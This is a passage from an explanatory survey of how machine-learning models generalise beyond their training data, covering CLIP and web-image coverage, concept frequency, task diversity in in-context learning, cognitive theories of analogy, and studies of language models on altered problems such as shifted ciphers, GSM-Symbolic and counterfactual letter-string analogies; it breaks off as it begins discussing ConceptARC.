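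A new CLIP model trained without the close matches scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 50.2% for a model trained on all the data. Based on the trend among ImageNet models, a model with the same accuracy on unshifted images would score about 14%. The close matches therefore explained about 5 points, and the new model still had about 30 points of effective robustness, meaning accuracy above that trend. Mayilvahanan and colleagues took this as evidence that CLIP learns more general features from a large and varied dataset.

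But the deletion left many sketches in place, so the model still learned what sketches look like. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, sketches of cats could stay, and so could any dog sketch that was less similar to it than the closest ImageNet photograph was. Several of the same researchers tested this in a follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural (fine texture), renditions (flat or simplified texture, such as paintings and cartoons) or ambiguous. Using a classifier trained on part of these labels, they estimated that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the dataset from which the earlier study had removed close matches to all six of its test sets.

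The researchers used such classifiers to extract 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from LAION. They trained new CLIP models on sets of 57 million images and tested them on natural images and renditions, after removing test images of the wrong style.

| Training set | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million renditions, the rest natural | 39.0% | 40.8% |
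| 16 million renditions, the rest natural | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. The comparison with the random sample is slightly unfair, because that sample also had more ambiguous images, such as collages, which may have taught the model something about renditions. In the cleaner comparison between mixed sets, replacing 13 million natural images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered it on natural images by less than 1 point. The model trained on natural images may also have had a slight advantage on renditions, because the classifier that selected its 57 million images was set to a precision of 98%, so roughly a million of them may not have been natural.

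Training on more natural images did not make up for the lack of renditions. With training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, models trained only on natural images were about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as models trained on random samples of the same size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues see no sign that larger sets would change this result, though that is an extrapolation.

The 2024 study directly challenges the first study's conclusion, but their measurements are compatible. A model can recognise a sketch of a dog without having seen a similar one if it has seen many other sketches, but it does much worse if it has seen hardly any. In Zhou, Ma and Ge's experiment on sums of digits, networks likewise handled new combinations of characters they had already seen individually.

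Natural images still helped models recognise renditions. When the researchers added renditions to natural training sets of different sizes, models with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. Similarly, a phishing filter trained on many kinds of scam may need only a few examples with QR codes to recognise parcel scams that use them. With no such examples, it could miss most of those scams.

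### How often a concept appears

Training data can vary in the subjects it shows as well as in style. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's performance on a concept depends on how often the concept appeared in training. They collected 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of animal, objects and activities, from 27 test sets. For each concept, they searched five training datasets and counted the image-caption pairs in which the caption contained the concept's name and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. They examined 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

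In all these settings, performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b·log₁₀(number of training examples with the concept)

If b is 8 points, a concept with 1,000 examples scores 8 points higher than one with 100, and one with 10,000 scores 8 points higher again. The first improvement corresponds to 900 more examples and the second to 9,000, which is the "exponential data" in the title. Over two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training sets, so most lay at the low end of the line.

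Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on frequent concepts because the training data contain close matches to the test images. They deleted the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a 200-million-image dataset and retrained. Accuracy dropped, but it still increased with the logarithm of a concept's frequency. They also found this trend in models trained only on artificial images and captions, which had a different mix of concepts.

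Let It Wag! is a new test built from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 points on the new test, so the gap narrowed as models improved.

The study compares different concepts within a dataset, which is weaker evidence than adding examples of one concept and retraining, because rare concepts may be harder for reasons other than their rarity. Telling a tropical kingbird from similar birds is difficult even with many photographs, and captions may misname rare species more often than common ones. The controls for similar images don't remove this problem.

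Concept counts also do not distinguish between styles, such as photographs and drawings. In the experiment on renditions, the training data of the model trained on natural images probably included many dogs, yet the model recognised relatively few drawings. A concept's frequency in the relevant style may predict accuracy better than its total frequency, although Udandarao and colleagues did not measure frequency by style.

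The gains from web data are also uneven across visual changes. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared 84 CLIP models with 127 models trained without captions, most of them on ImageNet. CLIP models were more robust on six of ten factors, including unusual colour, texture and size, but less robust when an object had an unusual pose or was only partly visible. CLIP models trained on LAION did better with unusual shapes, while those trained on OpenAI's data did better with unusual poses and backgrounds. Tu and colleagues found no training source that was best for every factor. If CLIP had learned a generally more abstract idea of each object, the improvement would probably be more even.

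### When a model starts to solve new tasks

Nobody can say exactly how varied a training set of web images is. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression, an artificial problem in which they could set the variety of tasks. Each task was a hidden vector w of eight numbers, and each example was an input x with the answer y = w·x plus some noise. The transformer's input contained up to 16 examples of a task, and it had to predict each answer from the examples before it. It had to work out the task from these examples alone, with no change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning.

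During training, w always came from a fixed list of M tasks. The test used new vectors from the same normal distribution that had produced the list. Two ideal predictors show what the transformer might do. The first knows the list and assumes that the task is on it. It estimates w as a weighted average of the listed vectors:

ŵ = Σ_i p_i·w_i, with p_i proportional to exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)² / 2σ²)

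where σ² is the variance of the noise. The better a listed vector fits the examples, the more weight it gets. The second predictor is ridge regression, which allows for any vector:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X and y contain the inputs and answers so far, and I is the identity matrix.

The two predictors can differ widely when the task is a single number instead of eight. Suppose the list contains only w = −1 and w = 1, and the true task is w = 0.4, which is not on the list. After ten examples with x = 1 and an average answer of 0.4, and with σ² = 0.25, the first predictor assigns almost all the probability to w = 1, while ridge regression estimates 0.39. More examples would increase the probability the first predictor assigns to the wrong task. When the true task is on the list, the first predictor does better than ridge regression because it has fewer possibilities to choose from.

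With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, its performance on new tasks gradually approached that of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues also identify a separate threshold, which for their main model lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above this threshold, training on more examples of the same tasks made the transformer behave more like ridge regression, which improved its answers on new tasks. Below it, the extra training made the transformer behave more like the first predictor.

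The result is surprising because the first predictor has the lowest possible error in training. With 32,768 tasks and the standard amount of training, the transformer saw each task about 3,900 times, yet its predictions moved away from those based on the list. Imprecise memory of the listed tasks doesn't seem to fully explain this. The researchers compared the transformer with a version of the first predictor that replaces each listed vector with a range of nearby vectors, and the transformer still did better on new tasks.

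The number of tasks needed grew only moderately with the problem's difficulty. When the vectors had 8, 16 and 32 numbers, the threshold was roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks. Covering the space of vectors equally densely would have required exponentially more tasks. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay also lowered the threshold but somewhat reduced accuracy.

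This is good evidence that variety can make a model learn a general rule instead of a list, but the tasks were new only in a narrow sense, since each was a linear regression with inputs and vectors from the same distributions as before. One limit is that the transformer Nguyen and colleagues tested did worse with more examples under strong concept shift. Raventós and colleagues also leave open how to count tasks in ordinary text.

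### Broader coverage or better abstraction

A broad dataset may help because it covers more of what the test contains, or because its variety makes the model learn features that also work on things it has not seen. The image experiments support the first explanation when a whole style is missing from the training data, since CLIP learned rather little about drawings from tens of millions of photographs. Coverage alone explains less once the style is present. The model trained without close matches to the test sketches was still about 30 points above the line, so it must have combined what it had learned about objects with what it had learned about sketches.

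The regression experiment suggests that a model can learn to abstract when its training data covers enough variation. Its transformers handled new values of w only after training on many different ones. Similarly, seeing many wordings of a scam might teach the phishing filter to disregard wording, but it would learn nothing about pictures if every training message consisted of text. A developer would then gain more from collecting a few messages of a missing type than from collecting another large batch of ordinary mail.

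### Why it is hard to call a test out-of-distribution

A researcher has to know what was in a model's training data to separate the two readings. OpenAI did not release the dataset for its original CLIP, so the experiments that removed images used LAION. A closed model that scores well on sketches can recognise them, but nobody outside the company can tell how many sketches it was trained on.

Access to the data solves only part of the problem. Whether a test set is out-of-distribution depends on the training set, so ImageNet-Sketch is out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet but largely in-distribution for one trained on LAION. Even ImageNet's training set contains some renditions, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate make up at least 0.4% of its images. In some of the tests, 5% or more of the images were also in the wrong style.

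The boundaries of a style are also unclear. In their 2023 paper, Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked whether a tattoo, or a small drawing on an object in a photograph, should count as a sketch. They also doubted that ImageNet-A, a set of images that one network misclassified, had a separate style to remove. In the later study, the classifiers used to sort LAION labeled a quarter of the images ambiguous at their normal settings and nearly two thirds at their strictest.

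Similarity raises the same difficulty, because the 2023 study measured it in the vector space of a CLIP model, and two images that are far apart there may share something that another model uses. Testing on material newer than the training data can rule out exact copies, but not familiar styles or subjects. So if a filter that runs on a closed language model catches the QR-code scam, its developer can't tell whether the model inferred the sender's aim or was trained on many such scams. The two cases lead to different expectations for the next variant.

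## How a pattern is recognised by its relations when its surface is new

A filter could use analogy to infer what a sender wants, matching a new message to an old scam whose parts play the same roles. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. The exemplar model measures distance feature by feature, so it can place two scams far apart even if they work the same way.

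Suppose the filter has stored a parcel scam that reads "We are holding your parcel. Pay £2 here to release it." A new message reads "Driving licence suspended. Settle outstanding fine by card today." The two have no words in common, but in both the sender claims to be withholding something the reader needs until the reader pays. To recognise the new scam from the old one, the filter has to retrieve the parcel scam from memory and map its parts onto those of the new message. It can then infer that the new sender, like the parcel scammer, wants a card number.

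### Matching the roles

Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) gives the best-known rules for mapping. An attribute describes one object, as in LARGE(x), while a relation connects at least two, as in COLLIDE(x, y). A higher-order relation connects other relations, as when one collision causes another. People who understand an analogy drop the attributes and keep the relations. For example, people who hear that an atom is like the solar system conclude that electrons revolve around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

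The theory also restricts which parts can correspond. Under one-to-one correspondence, each part of one case matches at most one part of the other. Parallel connectivity requires that when two relations match, the things they connect also match, in the same order. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, write this as

Map(R(x₁, x₂)) = R′(y₁, y₂) ⇒ Map(x₁) = y₁ and Map(x₂) = y₂

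Gentner and Markman (1997) give the example 1:3 :: 3:9. The 3 on the left corresponds to the 9 on the right, and not to the other 3, because each is the larger number in its pair.

Many relations can still meet these conditions, so the theory also favours relations that belong to a connected system. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom, because mass is part of the system that links attraction and orbits, and temperature is not.

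The filter might describe the two messages like this:

| Stored parcel scam | New licence message |
|---|---|
| WITHHOLDS(courier, parcel) | WITHHOLDS(office, licence) |
| PAYS(reader, fee) | PAYS(driver, fine) |
| RETURNS(courier, parcel) | RETURNS(office, licence) |
| CAUSE[PAYS(reader, fee), RETURNS(courier, parcel)] | CAUSE[PAYS(driver, fine), RETURNS(office, licence)] |
| PAYS(courier, customs duty) | |
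| STEALS(sender, card number) | |
| CAUSE[PAYS(reader, fee), STEALS(sender, card number)] | |

The Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that implements the theory, finds a mapping in three stages. It first pairs identical relations wherever they occur, so PAYS(driver, fine) matches the reader's fee but also the customs duty that the courier claims to have paid.

The program then groups these local matches into consistent clusters. When the two CAUSE relations about payment and return match, everything inside them must match too. The reader therefore corresponds to the driver, the fee to the fine, the courier to the office and the parcel to the licence. The customs duty can't join this cluster, because the courier would then correspond to both the driver and the office.

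In the last stage, the program merges compatible clusters and scores the results, favouring deep systems. The mapping with four connected relations scores higher than the one that matches only the customs duty with the fine.

In the stored scam, paying the fee leads to the theft of a card number. The new message lacks this relation, but the relation connects to the matched system, so substitution gives CAUSE[PAYS(driver, fine), STEALS(sender, card number)]. The filter therefore treats theft as a possible result of paying the fine. Gentner and Markman call this a candidate inference and stress that it is only a guess, which needs a separate check. The courier's genuine customs bill also requires a payment in return for a parcel, so the same mapping would wrongly predict theft there.

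### Why people miss analogies they could use

The mapping above started with the right old scam already chosen. People often fail to find the right old case, as experiments with the radiation problem show. A doctor who cannot operate must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also kill the healthy tissue on the way, while weaker rays harm neither. The doctor can aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Karl Duncker, who devised the problem, found that only 2 of 42 people reached this solution, both with prompting.

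In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) first gave participants a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would destroy a large force, but small groups could pass safely. In one version, the general splits up his army and the groups converge on the fortress from all sides. Other versions began the same way but had a different solution. The researchers assigned 10 students to each condition and told those who had read a story to use it as a hint.

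| Story | Proposed converging weak rays | Proposed an open passage, such as the gullet | Proposed an operation or a tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups converge | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| General finds an open road | 10% | 70% | 50% |
| Army digs a tunnel | 20% | 30% | 80% |
| No story | 0% | 20% | 50% |

Students were more likely to propose a solution if they had read the story that matched it. This was true of the tunnel story even though the problem rules out surgery, so some students carried over an inference that did not fit the new case. The 100% figure is probably higher than people would reach alone, because students could reread the story and the experimenter prompted those who had not found the matching solution.

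In later experiments, Gick and Holyoak left out the hint for some participants, and far fewer of them found the solution. This happened whether the story came alone, with two irrelevant ones, or between two attempts at the problem. Pedone et al. (2001) summarise the typical rates as about 10% with no story, 30% with the story and a further 50% after the hint. Most of the people who could use the analogy therefore hadn't thought of it themselves. Bauernschmidt replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

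From the hint, people learn only that something they read earlier may help, and they still have to work out which parts correspond. Researchers therefore study retrieval by comparing groups with and without a hint, as Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain. The fortress story is also hard to retrieve. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that people use analogies without prompting much less often when the two cases come from different fields and look different.

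### What brings an old case to mind

In early studies of retrieval, participants memorised a set of cases and later read new ones. Gentner reports that they mostly recalled cases that resembled the new one on the surface, and failed to recall those that shared its relations. According to Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, people do this even though they prefer relational similarity when they judge analogies.

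Critics objected that memorising an experimenter's stories has little to do with ordinary memory, and people did produce many more analogies when the task was to persuade someone. But these people may have made up their analogies on the spot. To rule this out, Trench and Minervino (2015) used popular films participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to argue a point about a situation with the same structure as a scene in one of the films. In their arguments, 70% of participants used the film if their situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% if it did not.

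MAC/FAC, a model that Kenneth Forbus, Dedre Gentner and Keith Law published in 1995, explains this pattern by the cost of searching memory. The name stands for "many are called but few are chosen". Structural matching is too slow to run on everything a person remembers, so a cheap filter comes first. The MAC stage reduces each case to a list of how often each attribute and relation occurs in it, and ignores what they connect. It then compares two lists a and b by their overlap:

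score = Σ_k a_k·b_k / √(Σ_k a_k² · Σ_k b_k²)

where a_k is the number of times attribute or relation k occurs in case a. MAC passes on the case with the highest score and any others within 10% of it. The FAC stage runs structure mapping on these few.

Suppose the licence message has six surface attributes, such as car and road, and the four relations in the table above. The filter's memory contains a genuine reminder to renew a licence, with the same six attributes and two other relations. It also contains the parcel scam, with six different attributes and the seven relations in the table. The reminder scores 6/√(10 × 8) = 0.67 and the parcel scam scores 6/√(10 × 17) = 0.46. MAC therefore discards the parcel scam before FAC can compare its structure with that of the new message. FAC receives only the reminder, finds no matching relations and has nothing to infer.

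If the lists contained only relations, the parcel scam would score 0.90 and the reminder zero. Something similar may help experts. Gentner says they become better at retrieving cases by their relations alone, perhaps because they have learned general schemas and technical terms for them. Comparing two cases also makes their common structure easier to remember, especially if it has a name. A developer could likewise try labelling scams by how they work, such as "payment to release something withheld", instead of by the company they imitate.

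Filtering by surface is often good enough, because in ordinary life things that look alike tend to work alike. A reworded parcel scam still mentions a parcel, which helps bring the old one to mind, but the licence message lacks that cue.

### When the description has to change

The two relations in the worked mapping matched only because it assumed that the filter would describe both "holding" a parcel and "suspending" a licence as WITHHOLDS. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, report the criticism that structure-mapping theory starts from ready-made descriptions and doesn't explain how people find the relevant relations.

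The fortress story raises the same problem, because the general captures a fortress while the doctor destroys a tumour, and these relations match only if both are described as overcoming something. Gick and Holyoak also point out that the mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays, which correspond to the army, would themselves cause the destruction. The cases match better at a more abstract level, where a direct attack at full strength is impossible in both. But a description that is too abstract omits correspondences a person needs to find the solution.

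Psychologists call such changes of description re-representation. According to Musker and colleagues, the first model to try to explain it was Copycat, a program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell. Copycat solves letter-string puzzles and builds its descriptions of the strings while it looks for a mapping. For example, if abc becomes abd, what does lmn become? Most people would replace the last letter with its successor and answer lmo. The answer lmd, which replaces the last letter with d, also fits the example but ignores the relation between c and d.

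The puzzle is harder when the string is xyz. The obvious rule would replace z with its successor, and Copycat's alphabet ends at z. This obstacle draws the program's attention to the fact that z is the last letter of the alphabet, while abc starts with the first. If a corresponds to z, then "first" has to correspond to "last", and the program can exchange other concepts for their opposites too. Hofstadter and Mitchell call such an exchange a slippage. "Rightmost" slips to "leftmost" and "successor" slips to "predecessor":

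replace the rightmost letter with its successor → replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor

The new rule turns x into w, so the answer is wyz. The strings abc and xyz mirror each other, since abc runs forwards from the start of the alphabet and xyz, read from right to left, runs backwards from the end.

Copycat stores its concepts in a network, and the distance between two concepts can shrink while the program runs. "Successor" and "predecessor" move closer together when the idea of opposites becomes active, which makes a slippage between them more likely. The program makes many of its choices at random, so its answers vary. It gives the literal answer xyd more often than wyz, although wyz scores higher on its own measure of how well an answer fits. Musker and colleagues note that nobody has successfully applied Copycat outside artificial domains such as letter strings. A phishing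 filter would need a similar network for fees, fines, parcels and licences, and if it allowed too many slippages, almost any request for money would match a scam.

### A circuit for abstract rules

Language models have no built-in procedure for mapping, but researchers have found parts of some models that handle symbols in a comparable way. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied three small open models on a task in which the meaning of the words does not matter. Each example has three words. Under the ABA rule, the third word repeats the first, as in "lamp river lamp", and under the ABB rule it repeats the second. After several examples, the model gets two new words and must supply the third.

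Yang and colleagues identified the circuit for this task in 2025. It consists of attention heads, the components of a transformer that pass information between positions in a text. Abstraction heads convert words into symbols for their roles, such as A and B. Induction heads continue the sequence of symbols, so under the ABA rule they predict A after A and B. Retrieval heads then find the word that A stands for in the new example.

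Wessel examined how the circuit's behaviour changes as the number of examples grows. On the ABA rule, Gemma 2-2B was right 17% of the time after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten. The circuit used mostly the same heads throughout, but their influence on the answer grew, eightfold for one induction head. The growth was less regular in Qwen 3-4B. Its strongest induction head had the most influence after two examples and less after ten than after one, perhaps because other heads had taken over part of its function.

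To test whether the circuit was already usable after one example, Wessel recorded the heads' activity in ten-example prompts and copied it into one-example prompts. The table shows accuracy on the ABA rule.

| Activity copied | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 59.5% | 27.0% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 9.0% | 66.5% | 30.0% |
| Induction heads, prompts share words | 70.5% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
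| Induction heads, prompts share no words | 54.0% | 83.0% | 56.0% |
| All three stages | 87.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% |

Copying the induction heads' activity helped even when the two prompts had no words in common, so these heads carry information about the rule itself. In Llama the benefit was the same whether or not the prompts shared words, but in Gemma and Qwen part of it depended on shared words.

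The later stages work even without examples. A two-word prompt does not show which rule to follow, and Gemma followed ABA only 1% of the time. Copying in the activity of the induction and retrieval heads from ABA prompts raised this to 56%. Copying in their activity from ABB prompts led Gemma to give the ABB answer instead.

Wessel then replaced the examples with a single vector for each rule, computed from the average output of the important heads. Without examples, adding an amplified ABA vector raised accuracy to 86%, but only to 13% when the retrieval heads were switched off. The vector could supply the rule, but the model still needed the retrieval heads to turn it into a word.

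Wessel concludes that the examples mainly strengthen a computation the model's weights can already perform. The evidence is good for these two rules, but they only require copying a word. Gemma used the same leading induction and retrieval heads on letter-string puzzles, but its abstraction heads were partly different, and the copying experiments did not cover these puzzles. The examples were also in the prompt, so the model never had to retrieve a similar case from its training.

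### What models represent and what they answer

A model might represent an analogy internally and still fail to report it. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, looked for such cases using probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to see what information it contains. They probed Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and also prompted Llama models and two commercial models to score candidate matches.

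One task was to find stories that illustrate the same proverb, whether or not their characters and settings were alike. The other was to find parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "health might be wounded" and "life might die". Both tasks were scored by mean average precision, which is 1 when all the true matches come first in the ranking. If two true matches rank first and fourth, for example, the precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/4 at the second, for an average of 0.75.

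| Model and method | Stories with the same proverb | Parallel phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, probed | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Llama, prompted | 0.35 | 0.17–0.18 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.82 | 0.91 |

McGovern and colleagues interpret the gap for parallel phrases as a sign that the Llama models encode information that prompting doesn't elicit. But ranking the phrases only by how close together they were in the sermon scored 0.98, better than the probe. The probe used representations computed from whole sermons, which may reveal where each phrase was. The prompt listed the candidates in random order, which removed that clue. Much of the gap may therefore come from the probe's access to information about position, which is unrelated to analogy.

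The matching scores of 0.35 for stories may only mean that both methods failed. When prompted, the Llama models scored a true match above a false one 45% to 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The probe did little better than a plain comparison of the stories' representations, which scored 0.32. The commercial models' much higher scores show that the stories contain enough information for the task. Outside researchers can't probe how those models represent the analogy, because the models' internal activity is not public.

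## How well language models recognise altered problems and analogies

A model that matches stories by their proverb may be using the structure the stories share, or its training data may have included similar pairs. Researchers try to distinguish these explanations by changing the surface details of a problem, keeping the rule that determines the answer, and comparing accuracy on the two versions. This deliberately creates a covariate shift, and the researchers know the correct answers to both versions because they made the changes.

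A developer could do the same with the phishing filter. She takes 200 parcel scams and rewrites each one so that an airline is holding a suitcase and wants a fee in another currency. If the filter catches 180 of the originals and 120 of the rewritten ones, its accuracy has dropped by 30 percentage points, and it probably relied on mentions of couriers and parcels. But the new messages may be harder for anyone to judge, which she can check by asking people to classify both sets. The alteration may also require an extra skill, such as converting the currency to see that the fee is suspiciously small. Unchanged accuracy would be only weak evidence of abstraction, since the training mail may also have contained suitcase scams.

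### Ciphers and word problems

Some of the clearest early results came from shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "parcel" becomes "qbsdfm", and with a shift of 13 it becomes "cnepry". *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that these ciphers make good tests because larger shifts take more steps but are not always rarer. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common in tutorials, and internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. If only difficulty mattered, a model should do worse at 13 than at 5.

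In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 decoded at least half of the shift-cipher messages correctly at shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the web, and fewer than 3% at every other shift. The prompt named the shift and included an encoded sentence as an example, so the model had been told the rule.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of this work with o1, an early model that OpenAI trained to reason step by step before answering. They gave it five tasks, each in a common and a rare version, and the gap in accuracy nearly disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters.

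Differences can be hard to see when scores are that close to 100%, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the hidden message was likely text, but did worse at 12 when the message was less likely. The likelihood of the message also affected accuracy on ciphers overall, which ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. o1 wrote far more hidden reasoning for the rare cipher and the rare acronyms than for the common versions, even where its accuracy was the same.

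Some of this weakness persisted in the next reasoning models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that having a model write its own instructions for a task helped more at uncommon shifts than at common ones. The instructions also helped early reasoning models such as o3-mini at its low setting.

Word problems allow a similar test. GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024, consists of 100 templates made from 100 problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. According to *LPDS* (2026), the templates treat names, numbers and other details as variables and include a procedure for computing each new answer. An invented template might read "[Name] packs [a] parcels an hour for [b] hours and drops [c] of them." The calculation is always a·b − c, so the answer is 56 with the numbers 12, 5 and 4, and 45 with 17, 3 and 6.

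*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports that changing only the names and numbers in a problem significantly reduced the accuracy of the models of the time. Adding one clause reduced it by up to 65%, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026). An added clause changes more than the problem's surface, because the solver has to decide whether the clause matters.

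*Measuring Stability* tested models on the same 100 problems with seven types of alteration, each at increasing strength. Most changes in format and wording had little effect on the stronger models. Distracting text did affect performance, but only GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed. Small models remain more fragile. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters all scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. Further training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM-Symbolic from 52.9% to 70.7% when it used worked solutions, and to 79.6% when it concentrated on the logical relations in each problem.

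Letting a model write code doesn't necessarily help it handle altered problems. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that a method which turns each problem into a program was the least robust to changed names and numbers. The paper suggests that if the model translates a problem into code incorrectly, the program runs without error but gives a wrong answer, whereas a model reasoning in words has a chance to correct its mistake. The arithmetic in these problems is also easy enough that having a computer do it helps little.

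This suggests that new names and numbers are now a minor obstacle for strong models. It is uncertain how much of the improvement reflects better reasoning, because GSM8K and its variants have been public for years and newer models may have trained on them.

### The letter-string dispute

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve analogies it had not been trained on, at or above the average level of 57 students. One test used letter strings like Copycat's. If abcd becomes abce, for example, ijkl should become ijkm. Harder versions added further differences between the example and the new string, which the researchers called generalisations. In one, the new string has doubled letters, so iijjkkll should become iijjkkmm. They also tested stories, verbal analogies and digit matrices, a puzzle they devised in which the solver fills in the missing cell of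 a 3 × 3 grid of numbers.

Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected that similar material might have been in the training data, and Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell raised the same doubt in a first paper in early 2024. Both pairs tested GPT models on problems that used a rearranged alphabet. Suppose e and m swap places, so that m follows d and e follows l. If abcd becomes abcm, then ijkl should become ijke. A solver that has learned only the usual order will answer ijkm. The models did noticeably worse on such problems.

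Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that they had designed the digit matrices from scratch, so GPT-3 could hardly have copied the answers. They also proposed a different reason for the failures, which was that a solver has to count precisely to find each letter's place in a rearranged alphabet, and language models were known to count badly.

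To test whether counting was the problem, Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, which it typically used to look up the positions of letters. GPT-4 did about as well as the human participants with code and significantly worse without it. They conclude that its difficulty was with counting rather than analogy. They also report that 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

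Some of the improvement may have come from longer reasoning rather than the change in counting, however. The version with code usually reasoned at length before answering, while the version without code had to give only its answer. The version with code was also tested on only 120 problems, because the researchers had to read its answers by hand.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), a larger study from later that year, collected answers from 263 people, who each solved 14 problems. Some problems used the ordinary alphabet. Others used an alphabet with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters rearranged, or one that replaced the letters with symbols in a given order. The table shows accuracy across these alphabets.

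| Generalisations in the problem | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

(The symbol alphabets are missing from the last two rows and from GPT-3's score with one generalisation.)

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply, especially with symbols. The contrast is weaker on harder problems. On problems with one generalisation, people also did much worse with symbols, and on those with three, both people and models did badly with every alphabet. So the evidence that people are robust and these models are not comes mainly from the simplest problems.

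Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models could name the letter before or after a given one in each rearranged alphabet. Accuracy was generally high. This is some evidence against the counting explanation, though finding one neighbour is easier than solving a whole problem.

Difficulty with counting is a less likely explanation for their results on the digit matrices. GPT-4 scored 81.0% on the original version, ahead of people at 71.5%, and replacing the digits with symbols changed neither score much. But when the researchers moved the blank cell from the bottom right corner to a random place, GPT-4 fell to 47.7%, while people scored 77.1%. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a test matrix, so it had not misread the format. A likely reason for the drop is that language models are trained to continue text, and the answer continues the text only when the blank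 is in the last cell.

The order of the options also affected GPT-4's choices on the story analogies. In Webb and colleagues' own data, it chose the better of two analogies in 16 of 18 cases when the better one came first and in 11 of 18 when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell found that order did not affect people's choices.

Lewis and Mitchell showed that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much less robust than people on simple problems when the models had to answer at once. Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could solve altered problems once it had a tool for one of the steps, so failing such a problem does not prove that a model cannot reason by analogy. These findings are compatible, but both concern old models, and neither group tested a model trained to reason before answering.

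### ConceptARC and the rules behind correct answers

Research on reasoning models has mostly used puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers helps little. ConceptARC, an easier set in the same format, has 480 test grids built around 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside, or top and bottom.

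Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models on ConceptARC in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They gave the models the grids either as images or as text, with the digits 0 to 9 representing the colours.

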